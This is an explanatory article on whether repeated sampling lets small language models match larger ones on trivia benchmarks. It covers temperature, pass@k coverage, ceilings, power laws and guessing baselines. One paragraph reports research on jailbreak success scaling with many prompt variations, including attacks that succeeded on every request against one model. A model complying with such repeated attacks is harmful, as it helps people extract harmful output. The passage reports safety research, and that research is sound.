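# Can repeated sampling make small language models match large ones on factual questions?

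## What is being compared?

Repeated sampling means asking a language model the same question many times, each time independently and with some randomness in its choice of words. A language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Its predictions depend on its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training, and its size is how many parameters it has. Researchers have tried repeated sampling on models with 70 million to more than 70 billion parameters. A large model costs more to run than a small one, and its first answer to a factual question is more often right. But a small model's answers vary between attempts, so a right one may turn up among ten or a hundred even if the first was wrong. Whether that lets a small model match a large one on trivia depends a lot on what counts as matching.

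### How a model picks its words

Models read and write in tokens, units of text that may be a whole word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The vocabulary of possible tokens is fixed and typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands, according to *The Token Not Taken*, a tutorial by Hydari and Iqbal (2026) on why AI systems behave differently from run to run. At each step the model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary, based on the question and any part of the answer already written. A formula called softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A procedure called the decoder then picks a token, usually by a random draw in which a token with probability 0.3 comes up about three times in ten. The program adds that token to the text and repeats the process until the decoder picks a token that marks the end of the answer.

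Temperature is a setting that changes the probabilities before the draw. If zᵢ is the score of token i and T is the temperature, the probability of that token is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. Suppose only three tokens are in play, with scores of 2, 1 and 0. At T = 1 their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. At T = 0.5 the favourite rises to 0.87 and the outsider falls to 0.02, while at T = 2 the three stand at 0.51, 0.31 and 0.19. As T approaches zero the top token takes everything and the random draw disappears, which practitioners call greedy decoding. T = 1 leaves the distribution as the model learned it, as *Reliability Under Randomness* (2026) puts it in a comparison of models across temperatures.

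High temperatures make a model more likely to draw from the thousands of very unlikely tokens in the tail of the distribution, and even an occasional draw can ruin an answer. Many decoders therefore cut the tail off. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) describes the two usual methods, which are to keep only the k most probable tokens (top-k sampling) or to keep the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability exceeds a threshold (top-p, or nucleus, sampling). If the right answer begins with a token that has been cut, the decoder will never produce it in that form, however many samples one takes.

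One early draw can determine the rest of an answer. If a model is naming a birthplace and draws "Ber", the next token may be "lin" or "gen", but neither would be likely after "Os". Hydari and Iqbal calculate that with 50,000 possible tokens at each step, there are about 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible 20-token continuations. The draws come from a pseudo-random number generator, so a run with the same starting state, model and hardware conditions can reproduce the same text exactly. Users of commercial services rarely control these conditions. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* traces further variation, which remains even at temperature zero, to the way servers process requests in batches. The size of a batch depends on how busy the server is, and it alters the order in which the hardware adds rounded numbers. The resulting differences are tiny, but they can change which token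 is chosen when two are almost equally likely.

### Questions answered from memory

In closed-book question answering, a model answers without consulting documents, a search engine or other tools. Roberts, Raffel and Shazeer (2020), in *How Much Knowledge Can You Pack Into the Parameters*, introduced the term by analogy with an exam for which a student must memorise everything beforehand. Any facts the model produces must come from its parameters, so researchers call them parametric knowledge.

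To match large models, small ones would have to use extra samples to close the gap in accuracy seen when each model gives one answer per question. Roberts and colleagues took Google's T5 models in four sizes and trained them further to answer questions with no accompanying text (closed-book). They scored one answer per question, generated by picking the most likely token at every step. On the test set of the quiz collection TriviaQA, the score rose from 29.1% for the model with 220 million parameters to 50.1% for the one with 11 billion. On Natural Questions, whose questions come from web searches, it rose from 25.9% to 32.6%. *NanoKnow* (2026), which tested the nanochat family of small open models, also found that closed-book accuracy rose with size.

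Five collections of questions, or benchmarks, recur in the research on factual recall.

- **TriviaQA.** Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), in *TriviaQA*, gathered about 95,000 questions and answers that trivia enthusiasts had written for 14 quiz websites.
- **Natural Questions.** Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues (2019), in *Natural Questions*, used real queries to Google's search engine and had annotators mark the answers in Wikipedia.
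- **EntityQuestions.** Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues (2021), in *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers*, turned facts from the database Wikidata into questions with fixed templates for 24 kinds of relation, for example "Where was Arve Furset born?"
- **SimpleQA Verified.** Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *SimpleQA Verified*, selected and corrected 1,000 mostly obscure questions, such as "On what day, month, and year was Algerian artist Mohammed Racim born?" (24 June 1896).
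- **MMLU.** Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding*, assembled 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, from history to college mathematics, with four options each, so that blind guessing scores 25% on a first try and more with every further one.

These benchmarks differ in what they test and in how hard they are. MMLU tests calculation and legal reasoning as well as recall, whereas EntityQuestions tests almost nothing but recall. Haas and colleagues consider TriviaQA and Natural Questions saturated, meaning that the strongest models score too high on them to be told apart. Their own set is derived from SimpleQA, a collection of 4,326 questions that *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) introduced to be hard for the leading models of the day. They made theirs harder by removing questions that all the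 leading models they tried got right. A low score on their set is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on ordinary pub-quiz questions.

A wrong answer on any of these does not show whether the model ever saw the fact in training. Some benchmarks are designed to reduce this uncertainty. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, required that Wikipedia support every answer in its closed-book part, on the reasoning that a model has probably seen Wikipedia.

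Grading also introduces errors. When Roberts and colleagues checked by hand 150 answers that their automatic string comparison had marked wrong, only 62% were truly wrong. Of the rest, 20 were worded differently from the reference answer, 20 were acceptable answers missing from the reference list, and 17 were answers to questions that had no definite answer without more context. More recent studies often use a second language model as the grader, which handles differences in wording better. Repeated sampling makes grading errors more important, because a grader that sometimes accepts a wrong answer has a hundred chances to do so when there are a hundred samples.

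### Coverage and its estimator

Single-attempt accuracy, or pass@1, is the average share of questions a model gets right with one sampled answer per question. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of questions for which at least one of k sampled answers is right.

One could measure coverage at k = 3 by drawing three answers to each question and looking for a right one, but the result would depend heavily on the luck of those three draws. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, the paper in which OpenAI presented its programming model Codex, used a steadier method. They drew a larger number of samples, N, counted the c correct ones, and worked out what fraction of all possible groups of k samples would have contained at least one of those. For a single question the estimate is

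1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The denominator counts every group of k samples, and the numerator counts the groups made up entirely of wrong answers.

If c = 2 of N = 10 samples are correct and k = 3, there are C(10, 3) = 120 possible groups of three, of which C(8, 3) = 56 contain only wrong answers. The estimated chance that a group includes a correct answer is therefore 1 − 56/120 = 0.53. Drawing three samples one at a time without replacement gives the same figure, since the chance that all three are wrong is 8/10 × 7/9 × 6/8, or 0.47. With k = 1 the formula reduces to c/N, here 0.2. If fewer than k of the samples are wrong, it gives 1, because every group must include a correct answer. Averaging the estimates over all the questions gives pass@k for the benchmark.

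If two samples in ten are right, using 0.2 as the success rate gives 1 − (1 − 0.2)³ = 0.49 as the chance that at least one of three samples is right. This would be exact if 0.2 were the model's true rate on the question, but it is only an estimate from ten draws. The curve 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ flattens as p grows, so overestimating p raises the result less than underestimating it by the same amount lowers it. Over many questions, this method therefore gives results that are too low on average, which is why Chen and colleagues advise against it. However, their own estimator returns zero for every k up to N when none of the N samples is correct, even if the true chance of a right answer is very small but not zero.

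Temperature affects coverage differently from single-answer accuracy. At temperature zero, a hundred samples are all the same answer, apart from rounding effects. For a Codex model with 679 million parameters, Chen and colleagues got the best pass@1 at a temperature of 0.2 and the best pass@100 at 0.8. Higher temperatures make the samples more varied, and the extra wrong answers don't lower coverage. So a coverage figure describes a model at a particular temperature, and a comparison between two models can shift if the experimenter tunes the temperature for only one of them.

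### Where the idea came from

Repeated sampling first looked striking in programming. Codex produced a working solution to 28.8% of 164 short programming problems when sampled once per problem, and to 70.2% when sampled 100 times.

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, took the method much further and used it to compare small models with large ones. They drew up to 10,000 samples per problem, varied only by using a temperature above zero. The five tasks were two sets of mathematical word problems, formal proofs, competitive programming, and the repair of real faults in public software, where cost limited them to 250 attempts. Pythia-160M, with 160 million parameters, solved 0.27% of problems from MATH, the harder mathematics set, on a single attempt. With 10,000 attempts, it reached the correct final answer at least once on 57%. On the software repairs, DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct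 went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, passing the 43% that was then the best single-attempt result by any system. With repeated attempts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an instruction-tuned model (one trained further to answer requests) with 8 billion parameters, also outperformed single attempts by GPT-4o, then OpenAI's flagship, on the mathematics, proof and programming-contest tasks.

On the programming contests, all the Pythia models, up to 12 billion parameters, still scored zero after 10,000 tries. Brown and colleagues suspect that these models had seen too little code in training. This failure may be more relevant to trivia than the successes are, because none of the five tasks tests factual recall. A mathematics problem contains the information needed to solve it, and a different early step can lead to the same result by another route. The question about Mohammed Racim contains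 nothing from which to work out the date. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) later applied the same estimator to closed-book questions in *Thinking to Recall*, with up to 100 samples for each of 1,000 questions from SimpleQA Verified and 1,000 from EntityQuestions.

### Three comparisons

A claim that a small model "matches" a large one can rest on different set-ups. The small model may get many samples and the large model only one, as in the comparison with GPT-4o. Both models may instead get the same number of samples, or the same inference compute, which is the arithmetic used to produce answers. With equal compute, a model a tenth the size gets roughly ten samples for each one from the larger model.

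The conclusions can differ widely, as an invented example shows. Suppose the small model answers a question correctly 2% of the time and a model ten times larger does so 30% of the time. The table gives the chance that at least one answer is correct.

| Set-up | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| 100 small-model samples against 1 large-model answer | 0.87 | 0.30 |
| 100 samples from each | 0.87 | above 0.99 |
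| Equal compute: 10 small-model samples against 1 large-model answer | 0.18 | 0.30 |

The small model easily beats the large one when only the small model gets a hundred tries, and loses otherwise. The result depends on the starting figures. If the small model's success rate were 5% instead of 2%, its chance of at least one correct answer in ten samples would be 0.40, and it would win at equal compute.

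When Brown and colleagues gave the 8-billion and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 the same amount of compute, the smaller model had higher coverage on both sets of word problems and on the formal proofs, but the larger model almost always did better on the programming contests.

The appropriate set-up depends on the purpose. Someone who can only run a small model, for instance on a phone, may reasonably ask how many tries it needs to equal one answer from a large model elsewhere. That comparison is of little use for measuring what the additional parameters contribute, since the large model could have had more tries as well. Giving both models the same number of samples is a fairer test of the parameters' contribution. For anyone deciding how to use a fixed budget, the relevant comparison is at equal compute.

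### Coverage and selected accuracy

All the figures in the table are coverage, the score a model would get if someone could recognise the right answer whenever it appeared among the samples. Chen and colleagues interpret pass@k in the same way, as the score of an oracle that knows the tests in advance and picks the best sample. A person asking a trivia question has no such oracle and needs one answer. Selected accuracy is the share of questions answered correctly when a method chooses one final answer from the samples without seeing the answer key.

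In programming, coverage and the accuracy of the selected answers can be nearly equal, because a computer can run each candidate against a set of tests and keep one that passes. Word problems have no such check, and Brown and colleagues found a wide gap on them. They tried choosing the most common answer, choosing the answer that a separate scoring model rated highest, and combining the two methods. When Llama-3-8B-Instruct went from 100 samples to 10,000 on the MATH problems, coverage rose from 82.9% to 98.44%. The selection method that improved most went from 40.50% to 41.41% accuracy.

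Like the word problems, trivia questions offer no easy way to check a sampled answer, since closed-book conditions forbid looking up a fact such as a birthplace. A small model's coverage counts a question as correct if any of its samples is correct, which can only be determined with the answer key. A large model's single-attempt accuracy measures the answers a user would receive, so it should be compared with the small model's selected accuracy, which scores the one answer chosen from the samples without the key.

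## Why does coverage rise with more samples, and where does it stop?

Suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability p on each try. Each try fails with probability 1 − p, and if the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. Coverage on that question is therefore

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

When each sample has a probability p = 0.05 of being right, coverage is 0.05 for one sample, 0.40 for ten and 0.99 for a hundred. Each extra sample multiplies the chance of having no right answer by 0.95, so that chance falls exponentially. When p is small, about 1/p samples give a 63% chance of at least one right answer. *One Temperature to Rule Them All?* (Orly, Shem-Ur and Oz, 2026) uses 1/p to measure how hard a question is for a model. If p is zero, coverage stays at zero no matter how many samples the model generates.

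Over a whole benchmark, coverage is the average of 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ across the questions, each with its own p. Putting the average p into the formula gives the wrong result when p varies between questions. If p is 0.25 on every question, ten samples bring coverage to 0.94. If p is 1 on a quarter of the questions and 0 on the rest, the average is still 0.25, but coverage stays at 0.25 however many samples are drawn. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that, with two or more samples, any variation in p between questions keeps coverage below the figure calculated from the average. They also prove that, as k grows, coverage approaches a ceiling of one minus the share of questions with p = 0.

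### Two models with different ceilings

Two hypothetical models show how ceilings affect a comparison. The small model has p = 0.8 on 30% of the questions, p = 0.05 on 20% and p = 0 on 50%. The large model has p = 0.8 on 60%, p = 0.05 on 15% and p = 0 on 25%. Single-attempt accuracy is 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.25 for the small model and 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.05 = 0.4875 for the large one.

| Samples per question | Small model's coverage | Large model's coverage |
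|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 0.345 | 0.634 |
| 10 | 0.380 | 0.660 |
| 55 | 0.488 | 0.741 |
| 100 | 0.499 | 0.749 |
| No limit | 0.500 | 0.750 |

After five samples, both models have almost certainly covered their easy questions, and nearly all further gains come from the questions at p = 0.05. With 55 samples, the small model just passes the large model's single attempt. But the large model reaches 0.741 with 55 samples, and the small model is behind whenever both get the same number. Whether the small model matches the large one therefore depends on how many samples the large model gets.

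With enough samples, the small model's coverage can pass the large model's single-attempt accuracy whenever the small model's ceiling is above that accuracy. Here the ceiling is only slightly higher, at 0.50 against 0.4875, so the number of samples needed is very sensitive to the assumptions. If the small model had p = 0.05 on 25% of the questions instead of 20%, with fewer at p = 0, it would need 28 samples. If it had p = 0.05 on only 15%, its ceiling would be 0.45 and no number of samples would be enough.

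When two models get the same number of samples, the one with fewer questions at p = 0 eventually has higher coverage, even if it is less accurate on a single attempt. Suppose one model has p = 0.9 on half the questions and p = 0 on the rest, while another has p = 0.1 on all of them. The first model has higher coverage after one sample (0.45 to 0.10) and after six (0.50 to 0.47), but lower coverage after seven (0.50 to 0.52). So a small model could overtake a large one at equal samples, but only if it sometimes got questions right that the large one practically never did.

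Brown and colleagues found that, in mathematics and programming, models from the same family have coverage curves of similar shape. When k is plotted on a logarithmic axis, the curves can be overlaid by shifting them horizontally. If the fit were exact, the small model would always need the same multiple of the large model's samples to reach the same coverage. That multiple cannot stay constant if the models have different ceilings. In the example, 55 samples from the small model match one from the large model, but no number of small-model samples matches the coverage of 0.591 that the large model reaches with two.

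### How hard questions produce a power law

In practice p takes many values, not three. Let f(p) be its density, so that the share of questions with p between two values is the area under f between them. The share still unsolved after k samples is

∫ (1 − p)ᵏ f(p) dp, taken from 0 to 1

For large k, only questions with very small p contribute much, and for those (1 − p)ᵏ is close to e⁻ᵏᵖ. Suppose that near zero the density behaves like C pᵇ⁻¹, where C and b are positive constants. If b is 1, the density is flat near zero. Below 1 it climbs steeply towards zero, which means a large stock of very hard questions. Substituting x = kp gives

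∫ C pᵇ⁻¹ e⁻ᵏᵖ dp = C k⁻ᵇ ∫ xᵇ⁻¹ e⁻ˣ dx = C Γ(b) k⁻ᵇ

where both integrals run from zero to infinity and Γ(b), the gamma function, is a number that does not depend on k. The unsolved share therefore falls as k⁻ᵇ, a power law, even though the chance of failure on each single question falls exponentially. Roughly speaking, the questions still unsolved after k samples are those with p below 1/k, and the share of such questions is proportional to k⁻ᵇ.

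If p is spread evenly between 0 and 1, then b = 1 and the unsolved share after k samples is exactly 1/(k + 1), which is 0.5 after one sample, 0.1 after nine and 0.01 after 99. Coverage rises much more slowly when b is smaller. At b = 0.35, ten times as many samples still leave 45% of the previously unsolved questions unsolved, and halving the unsolved share takes about seven times as many samples.

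Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, worked this out to explain a puzzle in the data from *Large Language Monkeys*. On mathematics problems, the negative logarithm of coverage, which is close to the unsolved share once coverage is high, had fallen as a power law, but the formula for a single question predicts a much faster, exponential decline. The researchers re-examined the results of seven Pythia models on 128 problems and found that the decline was exponential on each problem. The estimates of p had a long tail towards zero, of the kind that turns many exponentials into a power law when they are averaged. The researchers also proved the converse, that under mild conditions coverage can follow a power law of this form only if the density of p behaves like pᵇ⁻¹ near zero.

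The same team also examined jailbreaking, which means trying many variations of a prompt to get a model to comply with a harmful request, and found an exception that supports the explanation. Most models followed a power law, but the success of attacks on Llama 3 8B rose faster than any power law would predict. Its distribution of success rates across requests had no tail of very small values, because attackers had succeeded on every request within their budget.

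The exponent b therefore depends on both the questions and the model. Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that the tails come partly from benchmark design, since benchmark builders aim for a spread of difficulty with few questions that are too easy. They add that researchers may find curves that follow a neat law more interesting, and so report them more often. Benchmark design matters for trivia too, because removing the easiest questions, as SimpleQA Verified did, leaves a larger share near zero.

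### A ceiling set by storage

Schaeffer and colleagues' theorems assume a smooth density, with no block of questions at exactly p = 0. If such a block exists, the unsolved share falls towards the block's share of all questions instead of zero, and the power law describes only the unsolved share in excess of that limit.

*A Simple Model of Inference Scaling Laws* (Levi, 2025) assumes that a system has memorised a share A of the items in a test and always fails on the others. The system also sometimes fails to recall memorised items, with a probability that varies between items and follows a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1. As the number of samples grows, coverage rises towards A and the remaining gap shrinks as a power law. Levi fitted the formula to the coverage curves of three models on the same 128 mathematics problems and got exponents of about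 0.35.

The picture of a memory with unreliable recall suits trivia better than the word problems on which Levi tested it. A good fit on word problems is no evidence that A measures storage, and the paper adds to the doubt by offering a rival model that also fits the curves well. In that model, all items are equally hard but successive attempts are correlated, so each adds less new information than the one before. At a typical fitted correlation strength, 100 attempts are worth about 10 independent ones, and 10,000 are worth about 50. The estimated ceilings run from 0.93 to 1 in the model with varying difficulty, but from 0.8 to 0.95 in the one with correlated attempts.

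There are good grounds for preferring varying difficulty as the explanation. Samples drawn separately from the same prompt are independent by construction, and Bay and Yearick report that dependence between attempts at the same problem was close to zero in the records they examined. The disagreement over ceilings is still a reason for caution, because curves running to 10,000 samples did not settle where coverage would stop.

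### Zero or merely very small?

Softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so unless the decoder excludes low-probability tokens, every possible answer can be sampled and coverage can in theory reach 1 on any benchmark. In practice, some answers are too rare to find. A three-token answer in which each token has a probability of one in 10,000 comes up on average once in a trillion samples. "p = 0" in the two-model example is therefore best read as "too small to matter at any realistic sampling budget".

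No experiment can distinguish such a p from zero, and the usual experiments cannot even rule out values that matter. If N samples are all wrong, the largest plausible p is the one that gives N failures in a row a 5% chance. Setting (1 − p)ᴺ = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/N), which is close to 3/N. *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens* (2026) uses this limit for attacks that never succeeded against language models.

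| Wrong answers in a row | Upper limit on p (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 998 | 0.30% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Medical researchers have long faced the same problem with side effects that no patient in a trial suffered. *Confidence intervals for maximum unseen probabilities, with application to sequential sampling design* (2026) cites 1983 work on it by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. *Practical Boundary Degeneracy and Reverse-Martingale Limits in Sequential Binary Models* (2026) calculates that one needs 299 failures in a row to treat p as below 1%. So a trivia question that a model misses 100 times may still have a p of 3%, and if it does, another 200 samples would almost certainly include the answer.

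Looking at many questions together helps. If 500 questions all had p = 0.03, only about 24 would still be unsolved after 100 samples each, so finding all 500 unsolved would rule out p = 0.03 for the whole set. But pooling has a limit too. Tian, Kong and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Populations of Parameters*, show that t trials per item carry no information about the distribution of p beyond its first t moments, which are the averages of p, p², up to pᵗ. Different distributions can share all of these moments, and adding more questions will not distinguish them. A coverage curve measured up to t samples contains the same information, because the share of questions unsolved after k samples is the average of (1 − p)ᵏ.

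Imagine a benchmark of 1,000 questions, half of which have a p of one in a million. Drawing 100 samples per question gives 50,000 samples on the hard half, with a 95% chance that none of them is right. Coverage would then appear to have a ceiling of 0.50, but a million samples per question would cover about 63% of the hard half.

Extrapolating a measured curve does not solve the problem. The common method fits a straight line to the curve on logarithmic axes. Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, point out that the unsolved share may be the sum of a large part that shrinks quickly and a small part that shrinks slowly. The first few samples then mostly show how fast the large part shrinks, so the forecast is too optimistic. Questions with p = 0 are the extreme case, because their share never shrinks.

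Kazdan and colleagues instead fit a Beta distribution directly to the number of right answers on each problem, and suggest spending more of the sampling budget on problems that remain unsolved. Their forecasts came closer than those of the older methods to results from 10,000 samples per problem. Their method also avoids a bias they found in Schaeffer and colleagues' fitting procedure, which gave too much weight to the hardest problems. However, it assumes that p is above zero for every problem, so it always predicts that enough samples will solve them all. It can therefore forecast coverage at a given budget but cannot show where a ceiling lies.

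### How temperature changes p

For a given model and question, p also depends on the temperature. In the earlier example with three tokens, raising the temperature from 0.5 to 2 increases the probability of the second most likely token from 0.12 to 0.31 and lowers that of the most likely token from 0.87 to 0.51. This raises p if the second most likely token is the right answer and lowers p if the most likely one is. At very high temperatures, p drops towards zero in both cases because unlikely tokens make most answers wrong.

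Orly and colleagues found this pattern in nearly all the questions they tested. They ran four models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters on programming, mathematics and puzzles about what characters in a story believe, typically drawing 1,500 samples per question at each of 16 or more temperatures. At temperature zero a model always gives the same answer, so p is either 0 or 1. As the temperature increased, p fell if it had started at 1, and if it had started at 0, it rose to a single peak and then fell.

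More varied answers raise coverage only if the variety makes the model more likely to give the right one. When a model is asked for someone's birthplace, a hundred different wrong answers give no better coverage than the same wrong answer repeated a hundred times.

The best temperature also depends on how many samples one plans to draw. With k samples, temperature affects coverage mainly on questions where p is near 1/k. Much easier questions are solved at almost any sensible temperature, and much harder ones stay unsolved. For the questions at p = 0.05 in the two-model example, Orly and colleagues' formula implies that changes in p matter mainly between roughly 3 and 61 samples. This fits the earlier finding that Codex needed a higher temperature for a hundred samples than for one, because at a hundred samples the questions that decide the score are mostly ones where the model's most likely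 answer is wrong.

Mixing temperatures may raise coverage further. Wu, Mirhoseini and Tambe (2025), in *On the Role of Temperature Sampling in Test-Time Scaling*, drew 1,024 samples at each of twelve temperatures from four small Qwen3 models. Across five reasoning benchmarks, the combined samples solved 7.3 percentage points more problems on average than 1,024 samples at one temperature, but the combined set was about twelve times as large. They made a fairer comparison with one model on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics contest. Going from 1,024 to 13,312 samples at a single temperature solved no further problems by valid reasoning, while varying the temperature solved two more of the 30 problems.

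Wu and colleagues conclude that some hard problems are solvable only at particular temperatures, but their case study is weaker evidence for this than it looks. The model solved one problem in 2 of 1,024 samples at a temperature of 0.7 and in none at 0.9. If its chance of success had been 2 in 1,024 per sample at both temperatures, all 1,024 samples would still have failed about 13% of the time. Orly and colleagues calculated the best possible mixture of temperatures and found that it usually had only a small advantage over a single temperature tuned to the number of samples. To compare a small model with a large one, it is probably enough to tune each model's temperature separately for the number of samples it will get.

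Neither team tested factual recall, where lucky guesses are a bigger concern than in mathematics. Wu and colleagues found that at 13,312 samples, the model produced correct final answers to some problems it had not solved before, but when GPT-5 checked the reasoning, it found that these were lucky guesses. A bare answer to a trivia question has no reasoning to check. A model that doesn't know when something happened, but picks evenly among 50 plausible years, has p = 0.02, and a hundred samples will include the right year 87% of the time.

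## How close do small models come on factual questions?

No published experiment appears to have compared the coverage of a small and a much larger instruction-tuned model, both of known size, using hundreds of samples per question on TriviaQA, Natural Questions, SimpleQA or MMLU. The available evidence consists of coverage curves for smaller models, single-answer scores for models of many sizes, and two experiments that measure something related to coverage. On Natural Questions, these results suggest that a model with 7 billion parameters needs a few dozen samples before its coverage equals the single-answer score of a model ten times larger. Some of that coverage may come from guessing, and on questions with few possible answers, guessing can account for nearly all of the coverage.

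### The gap with one answer each

The gap between small and large models depends on which models one compares. *Towards Fundamental Language Models* (2025) gives TriviaQA scores for open models with 135 million to 14 billion parameters. In Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, the score rises from 12.7% with 0.5 billion parameters to 29.4% with 1.5 billion, 42.4% with 3 billion, 50.4% with 7 billion and 59.6% with 14 billion. On average, each doubling in size adds almost ten percentage points.

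Size is a much poorer guide to accuracy between series. Google's Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters scores 50.8%, slightly more than Qwen2.5 with 7 billion. *Time Capsule of Testable Human Knowledge* (2026) tested five open models on clues from the American quiz show *Jeopardy!* and found only a loose relation between size and accuracy. The largest model was about four times the size of the smallest. Phi-3, with 14 billion parameters, did worse than much smaller models, which the paper attributes to training data that favoured reasoning and code over general trivia.

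In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) tested instruction-tuned models on Natural Questions, with one greedy answer per question. Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters got 30.2% right and Qwen2.5 with 32 billion got 27.9%, so the smaller model needed no extra samples to match the larger one. Comparing a small model from one series with a large model from another therefore mixes the effects of size and training data. Within the Qwen2.5 series, accuracy rose with size, from 21.4% at 7 billion parameters to 25.2% at 14 billion, 27.9% at 32 billion and 34.6% at 72 billion.

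### What the coverage curves show

Two experiments come closest to the missing comparison. In *Keep Guessing?*, Yona, Honovich and colleagues (2025) drew 1,000 answers per question from two sizes of Gemma 2 and from two commercial Gemini models, whose sizes Google has not disclosed. Yang, Zang and colleagues measured coverage with up to 256 samples for three models of similar size on TriviaQA, Natural Questions and PopQA, which has many questions about obscure people and things. Both teams plotted their coverage results on factual questions as curves without giving the values.

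| Benchmark | Models (billions of parameters) | Samples per question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| EntityQuestions | Gemma 2 (2 and 9), Gemini Flash and Gemini 1.5 Pro (undisclosed) | Up to 1,000 | Curves only, between roughly 0.2 and 0.7 |
| TriviaQA, Natural Questions, PopQA | Llama 3.1 (8), OLMo 2 (7), Qwen2.5 (7) | Up to 256 | Curves only, no larger model |
| Natural Questions | Qwen2.5 (7, 14, 32 and 72) | 1 | 21.4%, 25.2%, 27.9%, 34.6% |
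| SimpleQA | Llama 3.1 (8), OLMo 2 (7), Qwen2.5 (7) | 1 | 5.4%, 3.6%, 4.2% |
| MMLU | None found | – | – |

Gekhman and colleagues also measured coverage on factual questions, but mainly to compare models with reasoning switched on and off.

Results on Natural Questions give a rough estimate of how many samples a small model needs to match a large one. Yang, Zang and colleagues gave models extra training with reinforcement learning, which makes a model's correct answers to the training questions more likely. They removed every test question that asked about the same fact as a training question, so that the training could not directly supply the answers. After this training, the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model scored 34.1% with one answer per question, almost exactly what the 72-billion-parameter model scored without it. Trained models also often had the same coverage with one or two samples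 as untrained models had with 16 or 32. Together, these findings suggest that without the extra training, the 7-billion-parameter model needs around 16 to 32 samples for its coverage to equal the large model's single-answer score.

This estimate is rough. The single-answer scores come from greedy decoding and the coverage figures from random sampling, and the statement about 16 or 32 samples summarises several curves. The estimate also compares many samples from the small model with a single answer from the large one. When the large model went through the same training, its score rose from 34.6% to 49.6%, and its lead over the small model grew from 13.2 to 15.5 percentage points. Yang, Zang and colleagues conclude that the training mainly raised the probability of right answers the models could already produce. If so, the large model could also produce many right answers that it did not give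 as its first choice, and with equal numbers of samples the small model would probably still score well below it.

Grading errors could have inflated these scores. Qwen2.5 72B judged all the answers, and in a check of 200 answers it never accepted one that human annotators had rejected. Only 80 of those answers were wrong, however, so the true rate of false acceptance could still be as high as 3.7% at 95% confidence. Even at a rate of 1%, if the errors were independent, the judge would accept at least one of 32 samples on 28% of the questions for which every sample was wrong. The real effect would be smaller, because models often repeat the same wrong answer and the judge would tend to grade it the same way each time.

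### How far would guessing get?

Yona and colleagues tried to measure how much of the growth in coverage comes from lucky guesses. They took 128 questions from EntityQuestions, spread evenly over its 24 relations, such as birthplace or spouse. For each question, they showed the model five answered questions about the same relation and sampled 1,000 answers at temperature 0.7. They calculated coverage with the estimator that Chen and colleagues used for Codex.

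Yona and colleagues counted an answer as correct if it shared enough words with the reference answer. They measured the overlap with F1, the harmonic mean of the share of the answer's words that appear in the reference and the share of the reference's words that appear in the answer, and set the threshold at 0.5. Under the usual formula, "University of Bergen" would pass when the reference is "University of Oslo", since two of the three words match and F1 is 0.67. They checked a number of cases by hand and judged the rule reliable.

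Their guessing baseline ignores who or what a question is about. For each relation, the researchers counted how often each answer occurred in EntityQuestions' separate training set and ranked the answers from most to least common. The baseline's k guesses are the top k answers in that ranking. For questions about which position a footballer plays, for example, the guesses are the same for every player. The baseline's coverage at k is the share of test questions whose correct answer is among those k guesses. The researchers propose it only as a comparison for sampling.

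They also tried taking the first 1, 5 or 10 answers from the model and the rest from the list of common answers. If sampling keeps producing answers that a list could not supply, 1,000 samples should clearly beat 10 samples plus 990 common answers.

To express how much a model adds to guessing, they defined normalised coverage as

(model's coverage − baseline's coverage) / (1 − baseline's coverage)

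A value of 1 means that the model's samples include a right answer to every question. A value of 0 means they do no better than the list, and a negative value means they do worse.

Normalising coverage widens the gap between small and large models even in mathematics, as Yona and colleagues found when they reused the samples from *Large Language Monkeys*. The answers to the word problems in MATH are often small whole numbers, and the 1,000 most common answers in its training set include the right one for 73% of the 128 test problems. With 1,000 samples, Llama 3 reached 94% coverage with 8 billion parameters and 97% with 70 billion. The two models' normalised coverage is 0.78 and 0.89, a gap of 11 points instead of 3.

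Every Pythia model scored below zero. Pythia-160M reached 57% with 10,000 attempts, which is less than the list achieves with 1,000. The researchers also read ten solutions in which Pythia-12B reached the right final answer, and the reasoning was wrong in nine.

### Guessing on EntityQuestions

On the factual questions, the coverage of all four models rose steadily with more samples, but the list of common answers overtook all of them at large k, including Gemini 1.5 Pro. The mixture did better than either the list or the samples alone.

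The result depends heavily on the relation. The training set contains only 52 different answers for the position an athlete plays, but 9,608 for the name of someone's child. Yona and colleagues tested six relations separately with Gemini Flash. The list beat the model on playing position and country of origin, which have the fewest different answers, but did worse than the model on spouse and child, which have the most. The mixture usually beat pure sampling on all six, even with very few samples from the model.

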